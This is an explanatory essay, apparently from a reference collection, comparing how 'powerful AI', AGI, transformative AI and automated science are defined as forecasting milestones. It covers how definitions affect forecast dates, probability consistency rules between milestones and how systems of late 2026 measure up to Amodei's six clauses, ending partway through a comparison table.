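# Powerful AI compared with AGI, transformative AI and automated science as forecasting milestones

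## What a milestone definition has to settle

Powerful AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and automated science are four kinds of milestone that people use to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecast gives a date for reaching one of these milestones, or the probability of reaching it by a certain date. Companies, investors and governments plan around these dates and compare them, often without checking that they refer to the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differing definitions. Definitions do not explain all of it, because colleagues with the same training and data still arrive at very different dates.

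Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works autonomously and can run as millions of fast copies. He restated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). AGI usually means AI that matches or beats humans across a stated range of tasks, and the label "task-parity AGI" covers every definition of that form. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Automated science means one or more AI systems that do all the human work needed to advance science and technology.

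### The questions on which definitions differ

Any milestone that compares machines with people has to specify which people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and recording the percentage that a system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard of a well-educated individual, and expressly not the pooled knowledge of all such individuals. A Nobel Prize winner is a much higher bar. *From AGI to ASI* sets a still higher one for superintelligence, which must reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten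 years on a single problem. It limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because people perform better with better tools, and with good enough tools they could build the superintelligence first and give it the problem. The number of years between these bars depends on how fast AI improves once it enters the human range, which is disputed.

The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it performs them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Most definitions mark the range with a phrase such as "most economically valuable work" or "virtually all cognitive tasks". Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, complained in January 2026 that people read these phrases in massively different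 ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, treats the number of named tasks as a poor proxy for generality, which always depends on a stated scope, performance standard and resource budget.

A definition also has to settle how to combine results across tasks. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system could beat the median adult on average but still fall below the median in memory, and they expect a system with such a weakness to fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. If the definition requires success on every faculty, a system reaches the milestone only when its weakest faculty meets the standard.

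Whether a definition of AGI includes physical work can change the forecast date substantially. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure cognitive ability rather than physical hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility that AI will automate large parts of the economy before it can fold clothes. If that happens, AGI under a definition that includes folding clothes would arrive after much of the economic change that people wanted the forecast to warn them about.

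A definition also has to settle how autonomous the system must be. A system might answer any question at expert level and still need a person to choose the next step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its survey of definitions that OpenAI excludes such a system by including "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. Other definitions don't specify whether the system must be autonomous.

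Autonomy raises the awkward question of what counts as the "system". Burnell and colleagues favour testing a model together with its tools and the software around it, but they acknowledge that the verdict on a model then depends on its surroundings, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The surrounding software can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the standard set-up on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The same assessment separates what one system can do from what several can do between them. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of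 fluid flow, so the proof counts towards the abilities of AI in general and not towards Astra's.

Number, speed and cost are easy to overlook because they are fixed for a human worker, but they vary for software. Genewein and colleagues note that the owners of digital minds can copy them exactly, memories included, and can speed up their thinking with more computing power. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from ability, since it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they grant that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is far more useful than one that takes six hours. Cost alone can determine when a milestone is reached. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If two definitions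 differ only in the cost they allow, and one allows a thousand times more, it would therefore be met about five years earlier. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their estimate, which is that more capable systems may also need much more computing power to run.

A definition must finally settle whether it tests what AI can do, what people use it for, or what it causes, and this choice probably changes forecast dates the most. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; people adopt it in products and workflows; and its effects appear in productivity, labour markets or national security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months.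 Effects can still lag capability by years, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Some definitions are based on effects. METR cites two, one requiring $100 billion in profits and the other world economic growth of 10%. Others fall between capability and effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, define levels of transformative AI by the potential for impact because, they argue, nobody can be certain in advance what a given system will bring about. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, gives an example in which the date of the milestone is ambiguous. Suppose the AI of 2025, with no further progress, would take ten years to cause a new industrial revolution, while the AI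 of 2026 would take one. The 2026 AI causes the revolution, but the 2025 AI was already capable of it, so a forecaster could defend 2025, 2026 or the year of the revolution itself as the date of the milestone.

Cotra accepts the dependence on deployment and defines the milestone as a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself if every human died, with the robots, power plants and chip factories needed to sustain it. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to race to automate their own production once they can, so the gap between capability and deployment should stay small. Anyone who disagrees is disagreeing about the future rather than about a definition.

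A milestone definition does not have to settle whether a system is conscious. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies of AGI and concluded that performance matters, not sentience or the process behind the performance.

### Strict and conditional implication

If Anna has passed a driving test, then by definition she has taken one. Passing doesn't guarantee that she will own a car within two years, though she might if she has the money and lives somewhere without good trains.

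One definition strictly implies another if meeting the first guarantees, by the wording alone, that the second is met. For example, anyone who has passed a driving test has taken one. A conditional implication holds only if a further, stated claim about the world is true, as when we infer that someone who passed the test owns a car. Among AI milestones, beating every human expert at a task strictly implies beating the typical person at it. Whether a machine that does so makes the economy grow faster depends on who may use it, what it costs and what other obstacles there are.

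One capability milestone strictly implies another only if it demands at least as much on every dimension. "Better than the world's best at all desk work" sets a higher human standard than "as good as a typical person at all work, physical work included", but it covers a narrower range of work. Neither implies the other, so a forecaster can expect either one first without contradiction.

### What implication does to dates

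P(A by t) is the probability that a forecaster gives to milestone A happening by the end of year t. This probability must never fall as t increases. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri and colleagues tested AI forecasters for this kind of property, called monotonicity, with questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year.

Now let A strictly imply B. On the day A happens B holds too, whether it arrived that day or long before. So every possible future that contains A by year t also contains B by year t, and there may be further futures that contain B without A. Adding up the probabilities gives

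P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t), for every year t.

The median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks it as likely as not that the milestone will have been reached. If A's median date is 2035, then P(B by 2035) is at least 0.5, so B's median date can be no later than A's. The two dates may coincide, because the rule sets their order but not the gap between them. A forecaster who gives a milestone less than an even chance of ever happening has no median date for it.

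Someone who breaks the rule can lose money whatever happens. Say a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.4 by 2030 and B only 0.3, and will trade at those prices. A bettor sells the forecaster a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if A happens, and buys one for 30 cents that pays $1 if B happens, which leaves the bettor 10 cents ahead. If A happens, so does B, and the payouts cancel. If neither happens, neither ticket pays. The bettor keeps the 10 cents in both cases, and collects another dollar if only B happens.

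*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency in AI models' forecasts. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not improve its accuracy. Obeying the rule is therefore only weak evidence that a set of dates is right. A clear breach shows that something has gone wrong, though possibly only that a term was read in two ways. Small breaches mean little, because a forecaster seldom gives exactly the same number twice.

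The rule applies only to a single forecaster who uses the same background assumptions for both milestones. Stein-Perlman lists several assumptions that surveys should spell out, including whether the date assumes that no catastrophe comes first and whether it marks when the milestone is reached or when it becomes feasible. If A's date assumes no catastrophe and B's does not, A's median can be earlier than B's without any mistake. Dates from two different forecasters can also break the rule without either forecaster being inconsistent.

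Conditional implications yield a weaker rule, but a useful one. Suppose that if A happens by year t, B follows within L years with probability q. The chance that both parts of this come true is q × P(A by t), by the ordinary rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. In all of those futures B has happened by year t + L at the latest. Hence

P(B by t + L) ≥ q × P(A by t).

A forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.5 by 2028, and thinks B would follow within five years with probability 0.8, must give B a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by 2033. This is a minimum because B could also happen without A, or after A if A arrives later than 2028. If B has a 0.2 chance of happening by 2033 when A has not arrived by 2028, that adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, for a total of at least 0.5.

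To guarantee B an even chance, the forecaster has to add five years to the year in which A's probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Adding five years to A's median date guarantees B only a 0.4 chance. The floor falls with each further milestone. If B in turn leads to a third milestone C within five years, again with probability 0.8, the floor for C is 0.32 by 2038. The strict rule is the special case in which q is 1 and L is zero.

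### Why a forecast needs its definition

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Someone who gave "AGI by the end of 2026" a probability of 0.7 gets a good score of 0.09 if AGI has arrived by then. If it has not, they score 0.49, much worse than if they had answered 0.5.

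At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser writes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. If a forecaster gave a probability of 0.7 that AGI would arrive by now without specifying a definition, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 under a definition that today's systems meet and 0.49 under one they don't.

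A written definition does not always settle whether a milestone has been reached. Around the end of 2025, the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed, using the same definition, and gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of useful work the model could not yet do. The AI commentators Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage came closer to a test that a referee could apply. They named ten very different tasks and would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

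Forecasting platforms, where many people bet on or estimate the same question, need concrete criteria to settle their questions. Sarma and colleagues think these criteria narrow the definition of "AGI" and make it easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys that use a broader definition.

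## Powerful AI: smarter than Nobel laureates, in millions of copies

Amodei defined powerful AI in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition word for word in January 2026. The essay avoids the term AGI, which Amodei considers imprecise and too loaded with hype and science-fiction baggage. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024), a commentary from a legal-technology group, nonetheless describes powerful AI as quite similar to AGI.

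Still, Amodei's definition is more specific than most definitions of AGI, and it includes the number of copies and their speed. It covers only capability, so a company that built powerful AI but left it switched off would still have reached the milestone. Amodei treats the limits on what intelligence can speed up as a separate question.

### The six properties

Amodei has in mind an AI model that probably resembles today's large language models, though it could have a different architecture or consist of several models working together. It must have six properties.

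The intelligence clause requires a model that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Amodei names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing among the relevant fields, and says the model could, for example, prove unproved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.

Under the interface clause, the model has every channel available to a person working remotely by computer. It can read, listen, watch, type, click and browse, which lets it order supplies, direct an experiment, make a video or give people instructions. Amodei adds that it does all of this with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world".

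Under the autonomy clause, the model can independently carry out assignments that last hours, days or weeks, asking questions when a smart employee would.

Under the embodiment clause, the model has no body, but it can operate existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design new ones for its own use. A model therefore doesn't need to be able to fold clothes to count as powerful AI.

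Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires that the computers used to train the model be able to run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He concedes that the physical world or slow software may limit that speed.

Finally, in Amodei's definition, the copies can work on unrelated jobs or collaborate as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups trained further to specialize. He summarizes the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

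Powerful AI must have all six properties, so its arrival date depends on which property is hardest to achieve and how literally a reader interprets that property.

### How high the bar is

Amodei's interface clause requires more skill than his intelligence clause, although he introduces it with the word "again", as if it repeated the same standard. The intelligence clause covers only "most relevant fields", so a model can fall short in some and still meet it. The interface clause covers everything a person can do through a computer, and requires the model to outdo the best people alive at all of it. A model that outdid every laureate in the sciences and every programmer, but made worse films than the best directors, would meet the intelligence clause and still fail the interface clause, because Amodei's list includes making videos. A forecast based only on the line about Nobel laureates is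 therefore a forecast of an easier milestone.

The Nobel standard is itself imprecise. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, which are three of the five fields Amodei names. On a weak reading, the model only has to be better at programming than, say, a laureate in chemistry, who may be an ordinary programmer. On a strong reading, it has to be as good in each field as laureates are in their own. Amodei's examples favour the strong reading, because they include proving unsolved theorems, which most chemists could not do. Even on that reading, the prize is an odd measure of what Amodei calls "pure intelligence", because it rewards a particular discovery, which may have taken luck and twenty years in a laboratory.

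Anthropic (2025) set a lower bar in its March 2025 submission to the White House science office, requiring only abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates across most disciplines. It listed four properties: intelligence, interfaces, autonomy and control of physical equipment. It specified no level of skill with the interfaces. It kept the phrase about a country of geniuses but dropped the requirements for copies, speed and cooperation, so one slow and very expensive system could meet its definition.

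If "disciplines" and "relevant fields" mean the same thing, the essay's definition is strictly stronger than the submission's. A forecaster's median date for the submission's version can then be no later than for the essay's, and it could be years earlier. This matters because Anthropic's official prediction, that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, appears in the submission. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises the related possibility that "powerful AI" might name a range of capability, with the prediction referring to the bottom of the range and the essay describing the middle or top. He decides against this reading because it would make Anthropic's statements pretty misleading.

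Amodei's 2026 essay also includes a higher standard. To show the security risks, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people who are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". "Any" laureate is a stronger comparison than "a" laureate, and including statesmen adds political skill, which the original list of fields does not mention. The passage is an illustration, and the same essay repeats the original definition in full. Still, within fifteen months Amodei and Anthropic used four human standards for one milestone: matching a laureate, beating a laureate, beating the most capable humans, and being much more capable than any laureate.

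### Copies times speed

N copies that each work s times as fast as a person do as much work as N × s people. Amodei writes of "millions" of copies in one sentence and "each of these million copies" in the next, so one million is the low reading. The table shows how many people's work the copies would match.

| Copies | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million people | 100 million people |
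| 5 million | 50 million people | 500 million people |
| 50 million | 500 million people | 5 billion people |

The 2026 essay's figure of 50 million people is well within the original definition. Five million copies running at 10 times human speed would match it, as would one million copies at 50 times.

However, those 50 million people are also unusually fast. Amodei writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and then that the imagined country takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If the 50 million are copies with a tenfold advantage, they match 500 million ordinary people. At 200 times human speed, the least that "hundreds" can mean, they match 10 billion, more than the world's population. Amodei doesn't explain the difference, but he may mean "hundreds" for the raw speed of the software and "ten" for the pace of the country as a whole, including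 the time it spends waiting.

It is also unclear whether Amodei's speeds are per hour worked. If they are, round-the-clock operation multiplies the totals by about 4.4, because a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and software can run for all of them. One million copies at 10 times human speed, the lowest reading of the 2024 definition, would then match 44 million full-time workers, which is close to the country of 50 million.

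These totals treat number and speed as interchangeable, but for many purposes they aren't. One million copies at 10 times human speed do the same amount of work as 10 million at ordinary speed. But if a problem needs ten years of thought in which every step depends on the last, a fast copy finishes in one year, while the slow copies still need ten, however many there are. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a million of them may all miss an error that at least one of a million different people would catch. N × s is therefore better read as an upper limit on useful labour than as an estimate of it.

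Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check on whether running millions of copies is physically plausible. Its submission projected that by 2027, training a single leading model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Divided among a million copies, that is five kilowatts each. An advanced AI chip draws one to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so each copy would have about three chips. With five million copies, each would have less than one. A chip can serve many copies at once, but if the model needs long reasoning to reach laureate level, each copy will use more computing power and fewer can run.

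A company could therefore meet the intelligence clause well before the copies clause. Suppose its first laureate-level model costs ten times too much to run in millions of copies. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed workload, the company would meet the copies clause about a year and eight months later.

### What such a system could automate

Greenblatt restates the description as three claims about work, because people can directly observe whether a model does a job but not whether it is smarter than a Nobel laureate.

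The most demanding task is AI research and development, which powerful AI could carry on with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as it would go with human labour. The next is scientific research. In most of the relevant fields, powerful AI could take over virtually all the remote research work at any given company or laboratory, once it had enough context about the place. Last, it could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, or the remote parts of jobs partly done in person.

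Greenblatt does not expect powerful AI to do all of this at once, because there might not be enough computing power. He tentatively suggests there would be enough copies to do more than a quarter of the remote white-collar work in the United States, if their owners chose to use them for it and regulation allowed it. Suppose 60 million Americans, a little over a third of the workforce, have such jobs, so that a quarter is 15 million. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do the work of 10 million people if they ran only in office hours, and of almost three times the required 15 million if they ran day and night. At 100 times human speed, they could cover all 60 million jobs even in office hours. Greenblatt's figure is therefore conservative for most of Amodei's range.

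This reading requires less skill than Amodei's text does. A model automates an accountant's job if it does the job as well as the accountant did, even if it is no better than the best accountant in the world. Novels and videos also count only where somebody earns a living from them remotely.

Greenblatt may require longer autonomous work, though. Amodei's autonomy clause covers tasks that take up to weeks, but a research programme can run for years. A model could handle any three-week assignment and still lose track of its purpose over three years, with nobody to notice that the original question was no longer worth asking. This wouldn't be a problem if one copy could manage the others as a research director would, which the cooperation clause seems to assume implicitly.

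Greenblatt would count Anthropic's prediction as clearly wrong if AI obviously could not do any of the three kinds of work at the start of July 2027. He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He considers AI research the easiest of the three to judge, at least for employees of AI companies, who would see it happen. The other two would take longer to judge, especially if a company did not release its best model. Success in AI research alone would not be enough to qualify as powerful AI. In the timeline he built to fit Anthropic's prediction, AI research is automated in February 2027, and powerful AI follows in March, after the automated researchers have improved AI's performance in the fields where it lags.

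### The clauses against the systems of late 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has met part of the intelligence clause. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the release also proves the generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

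*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the four steps it took to check a proof of that length. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly that statement, not an easier one that resembled it. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them are mathematically guaranteed not to accept a false one.

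People are still working out why the proof succeeds. With the help of AI models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms. Rubinstein has yet to prove those statements in readable form.

Proving an unsolved theorem was Amodei's first example of what powerful AI could do, and mathematicians had failed to prove this one for more than 160 years. AI has reached the Nobel standard in mathematical problem-solving, on any reading of that standard. The case in programming is also strong, if less dramatic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. However, a skilled programmer is some way below the equivalent of a laureate.

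Success in mathematics is hard to extend to biology, engineering or writing. Lean can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid, but nothing comparable exists for a novel or a hypothesis about how a cell works. The intelligence criterion looks partly met: clearly in mathematics and probably in much of programming, but there is no comparable evidence for the other three fields.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of autonomy because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. However, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

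Time horizons measure autonomy more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The agent may be much quicker than the expert. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A year earlier, Greenblatt's extrapolation had projected 16 hours by the end of 2026 on METR's older tasks.

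The new result is closer to three and a half eight-hour days than to the working week that some press coverage reported. It therefore covers Amodei's "hours" and part of his "days", but not yet his "weeks". At the current doubling time, reaching two working weeks (80 hours) would take another five to six months.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an employee. A project made up of five such tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time. Horizons at higher reliability are much shorter. In Greenblatt's extrapolation, a horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability corresponded to one of 3 hours at 80%. If that ratio also holds for the newer tasks, a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to about five hours at 80%.

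The horizons are rough estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's original analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to the November figure, that factor gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, the upper end of which is more than one working week but less than two.

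On real work inside AI companies, the horizons appear to be far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured and 41 times Google's. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the measured horizons were 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. METR's chart would have suggested roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google.

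Critics replied that some of the tasks may be impossible. This objection is serious, because if a quarter of the tasks were impossible, no system could reach 80% at any task length. They also suggested that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be further ahead. I would be surprised if these points explained a gap of thirtyfold or more.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its own work to test the comparison between AI and a smart employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

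Models seem particularly weak at work that calls for judgement. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to tell how fast models are improving.

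Current models do not meet the interface clause. They can already read, listen, watch, browse and operate a computer, so they have most of the access that Amodei describes. But the clause also requires them to exceed the most capable humans in the world at every virtual task, and in these results they fall short of one organisation's ordinary employees.

The embodiment clause is the easiest of the six to meet because it sets no level of skill. A model that can write and run programs can send commands to any robot or instrument that accepts them from software, so it seems to meet the clause as literally worded.

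Outsiders can check only part of the copies clause. Models write text many times faster than people type, which fits Amodei's range of speeds, although a model that spends an hour on a wrong approach loses much of that advantage. AI companies don't publish how many copies of their best model their training computers could run, and Amodei didn't expect clusters of the necessary size until around 2027. Teams of AI agents are in everyday use, but nobody has publicly shown a million copies dividing up a large project as a human organisation would.

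AI research has had the closest scrutiny of Greenblatt's three kinds of work. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR based the evaluation on ordinary API access and information from Anthropic.

METR's researchers later saw far more of Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They also concluded that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic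 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even a reliable doubling of research speed would not meet Greenblatt's criterion, which concerns how fast research would go without people. If the models cannot do one necessary step, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, research could be twice as fast while human researchers do that step, but it would stop if they left.

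## AGI: parity with humans across tasks

Amodei compares powerful AI with Nobel laureates and the most capable people alive. Definitions of AGI vary more widely in whom they compare AI with, from a typical adult to the world's top experts. A definition with a low human standard can still be hard to meet, because some require an AI to reach that standard on every task.

### From the typical person to the top expert

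Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to coin the term AGI, sets the lowest standard. In the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", which excludes physical work. Legg argues that an AI below this standard would still fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher standard would exclude many people, whom we already consider generally intelligent. In the LessWrong discussion *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, one contributor says that so many definitions demand feats only geniuses manage because they usually start from the requirement that AGI be able to do anything that any human can do.

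Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI first attempts a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team then spends a month or two searching for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, and may look inside the system to find one. If the team finds none, Legg would accept that the AI is minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

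An earlier version left room for a few failures, because it required only "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus complained that even this version changed the standard he and Legg had publicly discussed the year before.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues set a somewhat higher standard, that of a well-educated adult, and also leave out physical skills. They score an AI out of 100, with ten points for each of ten abilities based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence derived from a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability's points are divided among its parts.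 For vision, an AI can earn four points for perception, three for generating images and video, two for visual reasoning and one for scanning a picture.

Graders can test by hand with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different totals. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, points out that the definition still leaves unclear whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted.

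GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model all the relevant documents again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

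They also warn that the total can mislead, since an AI with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way to combine the scores, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability impairs the whole. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, each between 0 and 1, the combined score is a generalised mean:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

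At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. Smaller values of p give more weight to weak abilities, so GPT-5's score falls to 49% at p = 0.5. As p approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is zero for GPT-5 because it scores zero on at least one ability.

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets several thresholds, based on the share of skilled adults an AI can match. "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are people who have the skill in question, so the framework compares an AI's English writing only with that of people who can write English. To reach a level, an AI has to perform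 at that level on most non-physical tasks. The framework rates autonomy on a separate scale.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans, but the natural comparison is with people who do the work for a living. Physical work counts, since much of it is economically valuable, but an AI might meet the definition without doing any. For example, if desk work earned 60% of all wages, an AI that outperformed people at slightly more than five-sixths of it would cover most work by value. The result could be different if "most" refers to the number of jobs instead.

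Hendrycks and colleagues object to measuring general intelligence by economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars.

Katja Grace and colleagues use two stricter definitions in their surveys of AI researchers. They define high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include physical work. They ask respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people have adopted. Neither definition requires a single general system, so thousands of specialised machines could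 meet them.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, excluding physical work. This resembles what Legg calls "full AGI", which can match even extraordinary feats such as inventing a theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI is trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity. Hassabis and Legg, both leaders of the company, therefore use "AGI" for quite different levels of ability, unless Legg adds "minimal" or "full".

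The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as a system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition excludes physical work, and the group also uses it for AGI in its charts. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions, uses a slightly lower standard for its own purposes: AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last months.

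### Compared with powerful AI

| Definition | Human standard | Range of tasks | Physical work | Cost or number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Typical person | All typical cognitive tasks | No | None stated |
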